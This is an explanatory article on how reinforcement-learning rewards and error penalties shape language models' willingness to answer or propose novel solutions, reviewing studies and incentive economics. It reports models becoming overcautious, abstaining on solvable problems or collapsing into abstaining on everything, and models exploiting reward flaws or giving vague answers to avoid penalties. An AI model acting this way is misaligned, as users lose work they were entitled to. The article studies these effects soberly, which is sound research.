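# How Training Rewards Shape a Model's Willingness to Propose Novel Solutions

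## What a reward tells a model about when to try

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text (pretraining), then to answer questions, follow instructions and write working code (post-training). Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

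Rewards affect both which answers a model gives and whether it answers at all. A model can attempt a problem or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Suppose training penalizes a confident error, meaning a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt, more than it rewards a correct new idea. The model may then learn to give safe answers, or none, on the problems where people would most like a fresh proposal. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and which part of training is responsible. Much of the disagreement depends on a few quantities that are easy to compute.

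### The training loop

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cycle in which the trainer samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model toward the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. Suppose the model samples 16 rollouts on a math problem, and 4 of them reach the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's average is 0.25, so each correct rollout is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm raises the probability of the correct rollouts and lowers that of the wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this type, also divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change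 the result.

When all 16 rollouts on a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, filters out such groups of rollouts. In the stage that trains reasoning, it discards every group that fails entirely, along with groups whose average reward exceeds 0.8. Problems the model can't yet solve therefore contribute nothing until progress on other problems enables it to solve them.

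Many training runs penalize a model for moving away from its starting behavior. This KL penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training maximizes the average reward minus the penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty to let the model explore further, and Chang and colleagues set it to zero for their reasoning stage.

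The two main methods differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as rewards. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness matter and there is no single correct answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the reward is 1 for a final answer of 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the check runs the program against a set of tests.

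According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), automatic checks are preferable where they exist, because a reward model makes errors that can overwhelm the learning signal. Chang and colleagues use both automatic checks and RLHF, but leave RLHF until last because a model can more easily learn to exploit the flaws in a learned reward.

A verifier is any person, program or model that checks whether a proposed solution is right. The usual RLVR verifier gives every correct solution a reward of 1, whether it is original or routine. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both get 0, so guessing never gets a lower reward than abstaining.

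### Coverage, calibration and repeated attempts

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. A model that answers 70 questions out of 100 and gets 63 of them right has a coverage of 70% and is right 90% of the time when it answers. Neither figure means much without the other, since a model can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing. (The word has another use. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, mean by it the probability that a model already gives to good answers before reinforcement learning starts.)

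A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a weather forecaster. On days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, forecasting a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

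On hard problems, what a model can do in several tries also matters. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 56% over 16 attempts. Training can change pass@1 and pass@k by different amounts. In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, pass@1 on a set of programming-contest problems rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, while pass@8 rose from 85.1% to 87.4%. The model became more reliable on its first try but gained much less in the range of problems it could solve within eight tries, though pass@8 also had less room to rise.

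Developers can reward calibrated confidence with a proper scoring rule, which scores stated confidence so that reporting one's true belief earns the highest score on average. The best-known is the Brier score, which *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives as 1 − (Y − c)². Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

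If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting a confidence of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. Overstating the confidence at 0.8 scores 0.96 or 0.36, which averages 0.72, and claiming certainty averages 0.60. The honest report scores best because the penalty is squared. A rule that gave c for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence, would average 0.52 for the honest report and 0.60 for a claim of certainty, so a model would learn to overstate its confidence.

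### The answer threshold

Now let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is the error penalty. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

The expected reward for answering is positive only when q exceeds the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% when λ = 1, 75% when λ = 3, and 90% when λ = 9. With no penalty (λ = 0), the threshold is zero, so any guess does at least as well as abstaining.

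Chow derived this result in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual statement, given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the best system rejects whenever its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. This matches the threshold under the point rule, where a wrong answer scores 1 + λ less than a correct one and an abstention scores 1 less. Dividing both losses by 1 + λ gives c = 1/(1 + λ), so 1 − c = λ/(1 + λ).

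A system can follow the rule without knowing its exact chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a rejection cost of 0.2 needs to establish only whether that chance is above 80%, so it would make the same decision at 88% as at 96%.

Kalai and colleagues also use the formula in reverse. They choose the confidence t that they want a model to have before it answers, then set the penalty at t/(1 − t). Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, treat λ as a setting that developers can adjust to suit the stakes. They suggest 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for help with homework, which correspond to confidence thresholds of about 99% and 50%.

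### What a novel success must pay

So far every correct answer has earned the same single point. Let a novel success earn V points instead, with the penalty for failure unchanged. An attempt with chance p of succeeding earns pV − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining when

p > λ/(V + λ).

Consider an idea with a 5% chance of working, under λ = 3. If success pays only the ordinary 1 point, proposing the idea loses 2.80 points on average (0.05 gained against 2.85 lost). To break even, 0.05V must equal 2.85, so the idea is worth proposing only if V exceeds 57. The payoff that a novel success must exceed grows in proportion to the penalty, and it grows steeply as the odds lengthen:

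| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold when V = 1 | V must exceed, at a 20% chance | at a 5% chance | at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 19 | 99 |
| 3 | 75% | 12 | 57 | 297 |
| 9 | 90% | 36 | 171 | 891 |

V here is the reward given in training, which can be very far from the discovery's value to people. A new theorem or a working drug may be worth thousands of routine answers, but under an ordinary automatic check V is 1. Raising V requires a verifier that can detect novelty as well as correctness.

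Human researchers often propose an idea while saying that it will probably fail, and the calculation leaves this out too. Under a rule with only three outcomes, a failed idea offered with that caveat loses as many points as a confident error.

### Three meanings of risk appetite

Talk of a model's appetite for risk tends to run together three things that can vary independently.

In the strict sense, a model's risk appetite is set by the lowest chance of success at which it will still make an attempt, judged by its behavior. A model that answers with a 30% chance of success has a greater risk appetite than one that answers only when the chance is at least 80%.

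A model's willingness to try new approaches also depends on how much weight the training goal gives to rare high outcomes. Suppose a safe method always earns 1 point, while a long shot earns 10 points 8% of the time and otherwise nothing. The safe method has the higher average, 1 against 0.8. But if only the best of 16 attempts counts, the long shot averages about 7.4 points and the safe method still earns 1. A risk-seeking objective, which gives the best outcomes more weight than the average does, would therefore favor the long shot even if the penalty for errors stayed the same.

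Another factor is the breadth of the search, meaning how many different kinds of solution appear among a model's attempts. During training, those attempts may concentrate on a few kinds, which researchers call diversity collapse. Breadth matters because, according to *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), a model trained with RLVR can improve only on attempts it has already sampled. Clay and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately simple task, training several models to produce a particular line from a film and rewarding only the complete line. A model that already produced the line in 3.5% of samples rose to 99.9%. One that started at about 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it stayed at zero, although it was the largest of the three. When they gave partial credit for near misses, the model that had started at about 0.5% reached nearly 50%. The largest model failed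 because it never produced the line that would have earned the reward, not because it was cautious, since it had no option to abstain and faced no extra penalty for being wrong.

A model can answer every question with the same stock method, and another can try many unusual approaches in its reasoning and then abstain because none looks good enough.

### When payoffs alone look like caution

Economists call an agent risk-averse if it gives up some average payoff for a smaller spread of outcomes. A model that maximizes average reward does not make this trade, but it can look risk-averse to an observer who does not know the penalty for wrong answers. Under λ = 3, for example, the model stays silent on a question it would get right seven times in ten, because answering averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points.

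Removing the penalty for errors is not enough to make a model favor novel answers. Suppose it can give a routine answer with a 90% chance of being right, worth 1 point if correct, or a novel one with a 5% chance, worth V points if correct. If errors cost nothing, the routine answer averages 0.9 points, so the novel one has a higher average only if V exceeds 18. With a penalty of λ = 3 points per error, the routine answer averages 0.6 points and V must exceed 69. The penalty raises the threshold considerably, but there is a threshold even without it because the model can give the routine answer instead.

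Telling a cautious disposition apart from unfavorable payoffs would require changing the payoffs and training again. If V were 100 and λ were 3, proposing the 5% idea would gain 2.15 points on average. If the model still withheld it, the model would be underestimating the idea's chance of success, or training would have failed to reach the policy with the highest average reward.

### Four views

Kalai et al. and Mohamadi et al. argue that error penalties are needed because a model that gains nothing by abstaining learns to guess. Critics argue that penalties can teach a model not to try. Che et al. prove that under certain conditions, a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error pushes a model toward refusing every question, including those it can solve. Another view is that training on average reward is a larger cause of this reluctance because, with or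 without a penalty, it concentrates a model's attempts on the solutions that already succeed most often. Che et al. also argue for training confidence separately from the answer. Under their proposal, the model always answers and reports how sure it is, a proper scoring rule rewards the report, and the people who deploy the model choose the confidence threshold.

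## The case for penalizing confident errors

The argument for error penalties grew out of a criticism of behavior cloning, in which developers train a model to reproduce human-written answers to questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, that this can teach a model to make things up. In one of his examples, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the training data includes a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer *Solo*. If that fact was in the model's pretraining data, the model learns to report what it has stored, but if it wasn't, the model learns to give a film title without any basis for it.

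Whoever writes the training answers can't tell which of these is happening, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a related point about human demonstrators who know more than the model that imitates them. Goldberg (2023), in an essay restating Schulman's argument, adds the reverse case, in which a model that copies another model's answers may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a list, because the model produces its own answers, and the invented ones are mostly wrong and score badly.

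### Scoring doubt

Schulman thought that a model could still learn from imitation which phrases people use to express doubt, and then learn from rewards when to use them. Schulman proposed scoring hedged and unhedged answers differently, so that a wrong answer is penalized less if the model expressed doubt.

Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.5 if right and loses 0.5 if wrong, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is q, a plain answer averages 4q − 3 points and a hedged one q − 0.5. A model that maximizes its average score will abstain when q is below 50%, hedge when it is between 50% and about 83%, and answer plainly above that. Hedging is the best choice in the middle range only because it shrinks the loss by a larger factor than the gain. If it halved both, a hedged answer would always average half as much as a plain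 one and would never be the best choice.

Hedging may not be enough to make a long shot worth proposing. The idea with a 5% chance of working loses 2.80 points on average when stated plainly and 0.45 when hedged, so abstaining is still better. Proposing it with a hedge would beat abstaining only if the penalty for a hedged failure were below about 0.026 points.

Goldberg describes a simpler version that gives correct answers a high score, abstentions a medium-low score and errors a strongly negative score, but warns that it is "not easy to get right". If a model never says "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reward, so it first has to learn to abstain by imitating examples. The model may also learn to abstain too often, which Goldberg calls an open research question.

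Schulman saw different obstacles. The reward models OpenAI used at the time predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but did not usefully measure how much better it was, and setting a penalty requires that measure. Schulman also worried that human approval depends on what sounds right. According to The Decoder, this could make it hard to train models to generate new knowledge, since a prediction about the future may look unconvincing at first.

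### An early test

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the score given for abstaining. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to answer multiple-choice exam questions and trivia, with the option to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version of the training and scored 0 in the other.

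On a four-option question that the model knows nothing about, a random guess averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. Accordingly, as the questions became less familiar, the model from the first version guessed more often and the model from the second abstained more often. Both still favored the correct answer on familiar questions.

Kang and colleagues also trained models by imitation instead of rewards. They trained one model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had been unable to answer. They trained another on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but did not match the labels to what it didn't know. Only the first learned to abstain more on unfamiliar questions, so training on many abstentions is not enough to teach a model when to abstain.

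Their explanation is that a model facing an unfamiliar question falls back on whatever response would have scored best, on average, across the unfamiliar questions in its training. That response doesn't depend on the question. This is useful for reducing invented facts, such as made-up birthdays, but less clearly good for research, where the interesting problems are unfamiliar almost by definition.

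### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Kalai and colleagues presented the general theory in September 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They define a "hallucination" as a plausible falsehood and explain it in two stages.

Pretraining creates the errors. Kalai and colleagues consider a set of statements, half valid and half random errors, and a sorter that labels a statement valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's own error rate when it writes is at least about twice the sorter's error rate. The exact bound subtracts two terms that are usually small after pretraining. One is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, and the other measures miscalibration.

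Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name, so it has to memorize it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program is a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Post-training could move a language model partway toward that behavior, so Kalai and colleagues ask why it hasn't moved models further.

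Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong reward guessing. An error scores the same as "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while one that says "I don't know" has none. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt.

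Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a 1-to-10 rubric under which an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a falsehood. They argue that adding a few specialized hallucination tests will not help much while the tests that developers compete on reward bluffing. This part of the argument is about developers' incentives, and the paper reports no experiment on it. In RLVR, right-or-wrong grading is itself the training reward, so the argument there does not depend on developers' incentives.

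### Stating a confidence target

Several human exams deduct points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the same for language models, with two conditions.

Kalai and colleagues propose that every question should include its confidence target t and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). (Their September 2025 text pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others, so developers would argue about which penalty is fair. If the question includes the target, one model can score best at every target by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. They call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets,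 without asking the model to report its confidence.

The second condition is that the targets go into mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where models write patches for real software and automatic tests check whether the patches work.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, and that this harm varies too much between uses for a benchmark to capture. It also calls the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy, because these categories ignore the size of an error and the many partial ways of expressing doubt. For example, a conjecture that its author labels as a conjecture fits none of the three.

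### What accuracy alone conceals

In a post accompanying the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher.

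Taking λ points off for each error reverses that ranking once λ exceeds about 0.04, because o4-mini averages 0.24 − 0.75λ and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages 0.22 − 0.26λ. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The comparison shows that a developer can remove about two thirds of a model's errors on a test like this while losing two percentage points of accuracy. It can't show what caused the change, because the two models differ in much besides their willingness to abstain.

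AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, deducts points for wrong answers in its main score. Across 6,000 factual questions, a model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets zero for abstaining, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. At its release, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero, higher than most of the models tested. Under the same rule, gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results come to −4 and o4-mini's to −51.

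### Telling a model about the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether telling models the stakes in the prompt is enough to prevent confident errors. They used 11 frontier models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts allowed "I don't know", stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error, and instructed the model to maximize its expected score. A control prompt mentioned no penalty.

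On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they never abstained in about 70,000 answers, though their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong only 6% of the time averages 0.94 − 6 = −5.06 points per question, while abstaining every time would score zero.

The results differed on the third test, GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of questions with no stated penalty and on 20.76% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.56% to 10.94%. So some models did abstain more under a higher penalty when the questions were hard enough, but the increase was far smaller than a 99% confidence threshold calls for.

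Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training has given models a habit of answering that prompts can't override. Overconfidence would produce much the same behavior, since a model that puts its chances above 99% on every question should answer even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100. One of their transcripts fits the habit explanation better. On a salary problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 called the question ambiguous, wrote that the safest course was to say "I don't know", and then answered 99,076.92.

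The grader marked that answer wrong, but it is correct if one salary was 30% higher than the other and both then rose by 40%, which is a natural reading of the problem. Mistakes in an answer key matter more when wrong answers are penalized. With right-or-wrong rewards, a sound answer marked wrong loses 1 point. With a penalty of λ, it loses 1 + λ, and training discourages the model from answering.

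### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues propose Reinforced Hesitation, a method that puts the penalty λ into the training reward itself. They first tested it on logic puzzles in which the model must work out which of five to seven islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 of these puzzles, in separate runs with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

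With no penalty, the model answered every puzzle and got about 84% right. At λ = 1, it got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5%, and got about 3% wrong. Judging by the difference in accuracy, it would have answered roughly a third of the skipped puzzles correctly, so abstaining on them was the better choice under a 50% threshold. It abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, although the prompt didn't indicate their difficulty.

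They then repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| λ in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

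The step from λ = 0 to λ = 1 is the best evidence for the view. The model loses less than one point of correct answers and nearly halves its errors. (A little of that gain is tidiness. Malformed answers count as wrong, and they fell from 1.59% to 0.21%.)

The tradeoff is much steeper when λ rises from 5 to 10. Correct answers fall by 19 points, while errors fall by only about 2.5. The model now abstains on problems that the λ = 5 model solves about 88% of the time. Abstaining is right under the reward, because the threshold for answering at λ = 10 is 91%, but it would look extremely timid to anyone who wanted the solutions.

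At λ = 20 on the logic puzzles, training failed and the model abstained on everything, even though a policy scoring well above zero was available. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with an error penalty of 20, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, because more than 99% of the answers it gave were correct. The λ = 10 run nearly failed the same way. About 80 steps into training, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that rate had fallen to 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that the model had kept its ability and was learning when to answer and when to abstain. Critics of penalties explain mathematically how training can collapse into constant abstention.

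### Asking again

When a model abstains, another model can still try the question. Mohamadi and colleagues use this in what they call a cascade, where each question goes first to the most cautious model. If that model abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious, and so on down to the model trained without a penalty.

On MATH, the full cascade got 89.97% of problems right and 9.96% wrong, using an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Without the last, unpenalized model, it got 88.54% right and 6.86% wrong. That is as many correct answers as the unpenalized model produces alone, with about 40% fewer errors. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalized model was slightly more accurate than the full cascade, at 91.05%, but needed about ten times as many queries.

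Asking the same model again when it abstains also helps. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model got 77.5% right on a single try and 92.5% when it could try up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and about four in five of the answers that replaced them were correct. So the model could solve many of the puzzles it had abstained on, and it had abstained because one particular line of reasoning had not worked out.

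This is a good reply to the objection that penalties make models timid, at least for problems like these. With retries, the penalized model solved more puzzles than the unpenalized model did in one try, and it also indicated when another try was worthwhile, which the unpenalized model did not. The reply holds only if the model still answers some of the time, because asking 64 times doesn't help if the model always abstains.

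### Other methods with similar results

Several groups have reached compatible results with other methods. *TruthRL*, which Wei, Yang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, rewards correct answers, penalizes false ones and treats "I don't know" as acceptable when the model is uncertain. Mohamadi and colleagues describe its reward as closely related to their own at λ = 1. *TruthRL* reduced wrong answers across several question-answering benchmarks.

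*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the error penalty at 1 and varies the score r for abstaining. Answering then scores 2q − 1 on average, which is higher than r when q exceeds (1 + r)/2. The paper's settings, from r = −0.95 to r = 0.3, correspond to values of λ between about 0.03 and 1.86. Moderate settings cut errors significantly without badly reducing performance, particularly in larger models. All the λ values tested are well below the penalties at which Mohamadi and colleagues had problems.

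*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward based on checking responses against retrieved documents. On short questions, the model replaced 20% to 50% of its wrong answers with "I don't know" and kept most of its correct ones.

In longer responses, a model can be cautious in a way that an abstention rate doesn't measure. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to avoid errors by including less information in their responses, and the training needed countermeasures to stop this. A model asked for research ideas could avoid a penalty in the same way, by offering proposals too vague to be wrong. In the same study, teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions did not harm its other abilities.

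### Setting the penalty low

Defenders of penalties want their size to vary by task. Mohamadi and colleagues say that the penalty λ should reflect both the harm of an error and the effort needed to check an answer, and that low values suit tasks where exploration matters. On this reasoning, a task needs hardly any penalty if a program can reject failed attempts at once, and an overly cautious model would suggest that λ was set too high for the task.

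How low the penalty λ must be depends on an idea's chance of success. If success earns the usual 1 point, a 5% idea is worth attempting only when λ is below about 0.053, and a 1% idea only when it is below about 0.01. The value of 1 that Mohamadi and colleagues suggest for homework is far too high for either. For ideas this unlikely to succeed, the penalty must be practically zero, which amounts to ordinary RLVR with an "I don't know" option that earns nothing.

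A developer could train separate models for medicine and mathematics, but most people use a single assistant for everything, so it would have to adjust its caution to the task. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested this by training one model on MATH, drawing the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

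A model trained at a constant λ of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better than the one given the true penalty each time. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. A model that ignored the stated penalty completely would do best by answering only when it was at least 78% confident, the threshold for the average penalty (3.6/4.6). It would do this even when told that errors carried no penalty. The real model adjusted somewhat to the stated penalty, but its behavior was closer to this than to the flexibility its designers wanted. Mohamadi and colleagues also note that another group's model, trained with a confidence threshold in the prompt, did not adapt to the threshold at all.

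This is also a problem for Kalai and colleagues, because stated confidence targets are useful only if a model can act on them, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that existing models may not be able to. The evidence that models lack this ability comes from small models and a few training recipes, and Mohamadi and colleagues treat the matter as an open optimization problem. Until someone solves it, "set λ low where exploration matters" is advice for choosing among separate models or ordering them in a cascade, but not yet something a user can ask of one model. The main alternative is to train the model to report its confidence and let whoever deploys it set the threshold.

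The experiments are also limited as evidence about novel solutions, because their puzzles, competition problems, medical questions and trivia all have known answers. The grader needs those answers to determine when to subtract λ. Mohamadi and colleagues assume that every question has a checkable answer and ask whether the model can find it at an acceptable risk of error. With an unsolved problem, a grader often can't tell a wrong proposal from a right one that nobody has verified. None of these studies measured originality, either.

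## The case that penalties teach models not to try

The answer threshold treats a model's chance of success as fixed. During training that chance can rise with practice, but only on problems the model keeps attempting. Once the model stops making a particular kind of attempt, training can no longer reward attempts of that kind.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time and would solve 80% with practice. Under an error penalty of λ = 1, its attempts average −0.4 points now and would average +0.6 later. Training on the current negative scores makes the model attempt fewer of these problems. If it attempts them only 1% of the time, about 85% of its 16-rollout groups contain only abstentions and provide no training signal. Only about 5% of groups contain a correct answer, compared with more than 99% if it always tried. With no penalty, the same attempts would average +0.3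 points from the start, so the model would keep making them and could improve.

The penalty in this example accurately reflects the model's current ability, but it also prevents the practice that would have improved that ability.

### Contracts that tolerate early failure

Economists have studied a similar problem in people, whose employers may want new ideas but can observe only results. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses in each of two periods between a conventional method, with a known chance of success p, and a new method that looks less promising at first. If the new method succeeds, its estimated chance of success rises to s, which is higher than p. A worker who explores starts with the new method and returns to the conventional one only if the new one fails. If every success is worth the same, exploring is better when the new method's initial chance of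 success is at least p/(1 + s − p).

Suppose the conventional method works half the time, while a new method has a 40% chance of being one that works 90% of the time and otherwise never works. The new method's first attempt then has a 36% chance of success, well below the conventional method's 50%. But a worker who tries it once, keeps it after a success and switches back after a failure averages 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 1.004 successes over two periods, against exactly 1 for the conventional method. Over three periods the averages are 1.65 and 1.5, a larger lead because the worker has longer to use what the first attempt revealed.

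The employer can't see which method the worker uses, so pay has to depend on successes and failures. A bonus for succeeding in the first period would backfire, because a worker who explores has a 36% chance of earning it, while one who uses the conventional method has a 50% chance. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, because the explorer achieves them 32% of the time and the conventional worker 25%. Manso proves that the cheapest contract that gets the worker to explore pays nothing for a first-period success alone, but pays for two successes in a row or for a success that follows a failure. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for the first failure. These results don't depend on risk aversion, because the model assumes the worker is indifferent to risk.

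The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also makes the conventional method more attractive. When workers are already tempted to use that method, the employer does best by promising to keep them on longer than their early results would justify.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to the bonus that backfires, because it scores each rollout separately and gives a failed attempt no credit for what it revealed. An error penalty also subtracts reward for the failure.

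Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, using laboratory experiments with 379 participants. In the main experiment, participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, color and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different recipe, so participants who moved there usually lost money at first.

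| How participants earned money | Tried other locations in periods 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 51% of choices | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% of choices | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods only | 82% of choices | 80% |

The fixed-wage group had nothing to lose by failing, yet it explored less than the group that earned money only in the second half. It was also less systematic. Only 55% of its members kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of the other group. Not penalizing failure helped, but it worked best when combined with a reward for later success.

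Ederer and Manso also gave the second-half contract to people who knew the game would end after period 10 if their early profits were too low. Only 45% of them found the best location. Adding a payment for those whose game ended early raised this to 65%. Risk aversion explains some of the effect of profit sharing, since the more risk-averse participants did worse under it. A model that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral, so the effects may not be the same size in models.

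In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for the same pattern in scientific careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, typically appoints biologists for five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction when a project stalls. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) last three to five years, pay for a defined project and are hard to renew after a failure. They compared 69 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 winners of early-career prizes who still had to attract other grants, especially from NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group.

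HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their results were nearly the same as the comparison group's for the first three years and pulled ahead only after four or five, so a review at year three would not have shown the benefit.

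The HHMI comparison wasn't a randomized experiment, so Azoulay and colleagues can't rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. The rise in flops is the best evidence against that explanation, since we wouldn't expect more failures from a committee that simply picked rising stars. HHMI also gave its scientists a lot more money, and per dollar they did not publish more papers than NIH-funded researchers.

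The comparison with language models has a more basic limit. Manso's worker accepts a probable failure because of what it will reveal about the next period, whereas a standard training algorithm only raises or lowers the probability of an attempt according to the reward that attempt received. Evidence about how penalties affect models therefore has to come from models.

### Practice that comes too late

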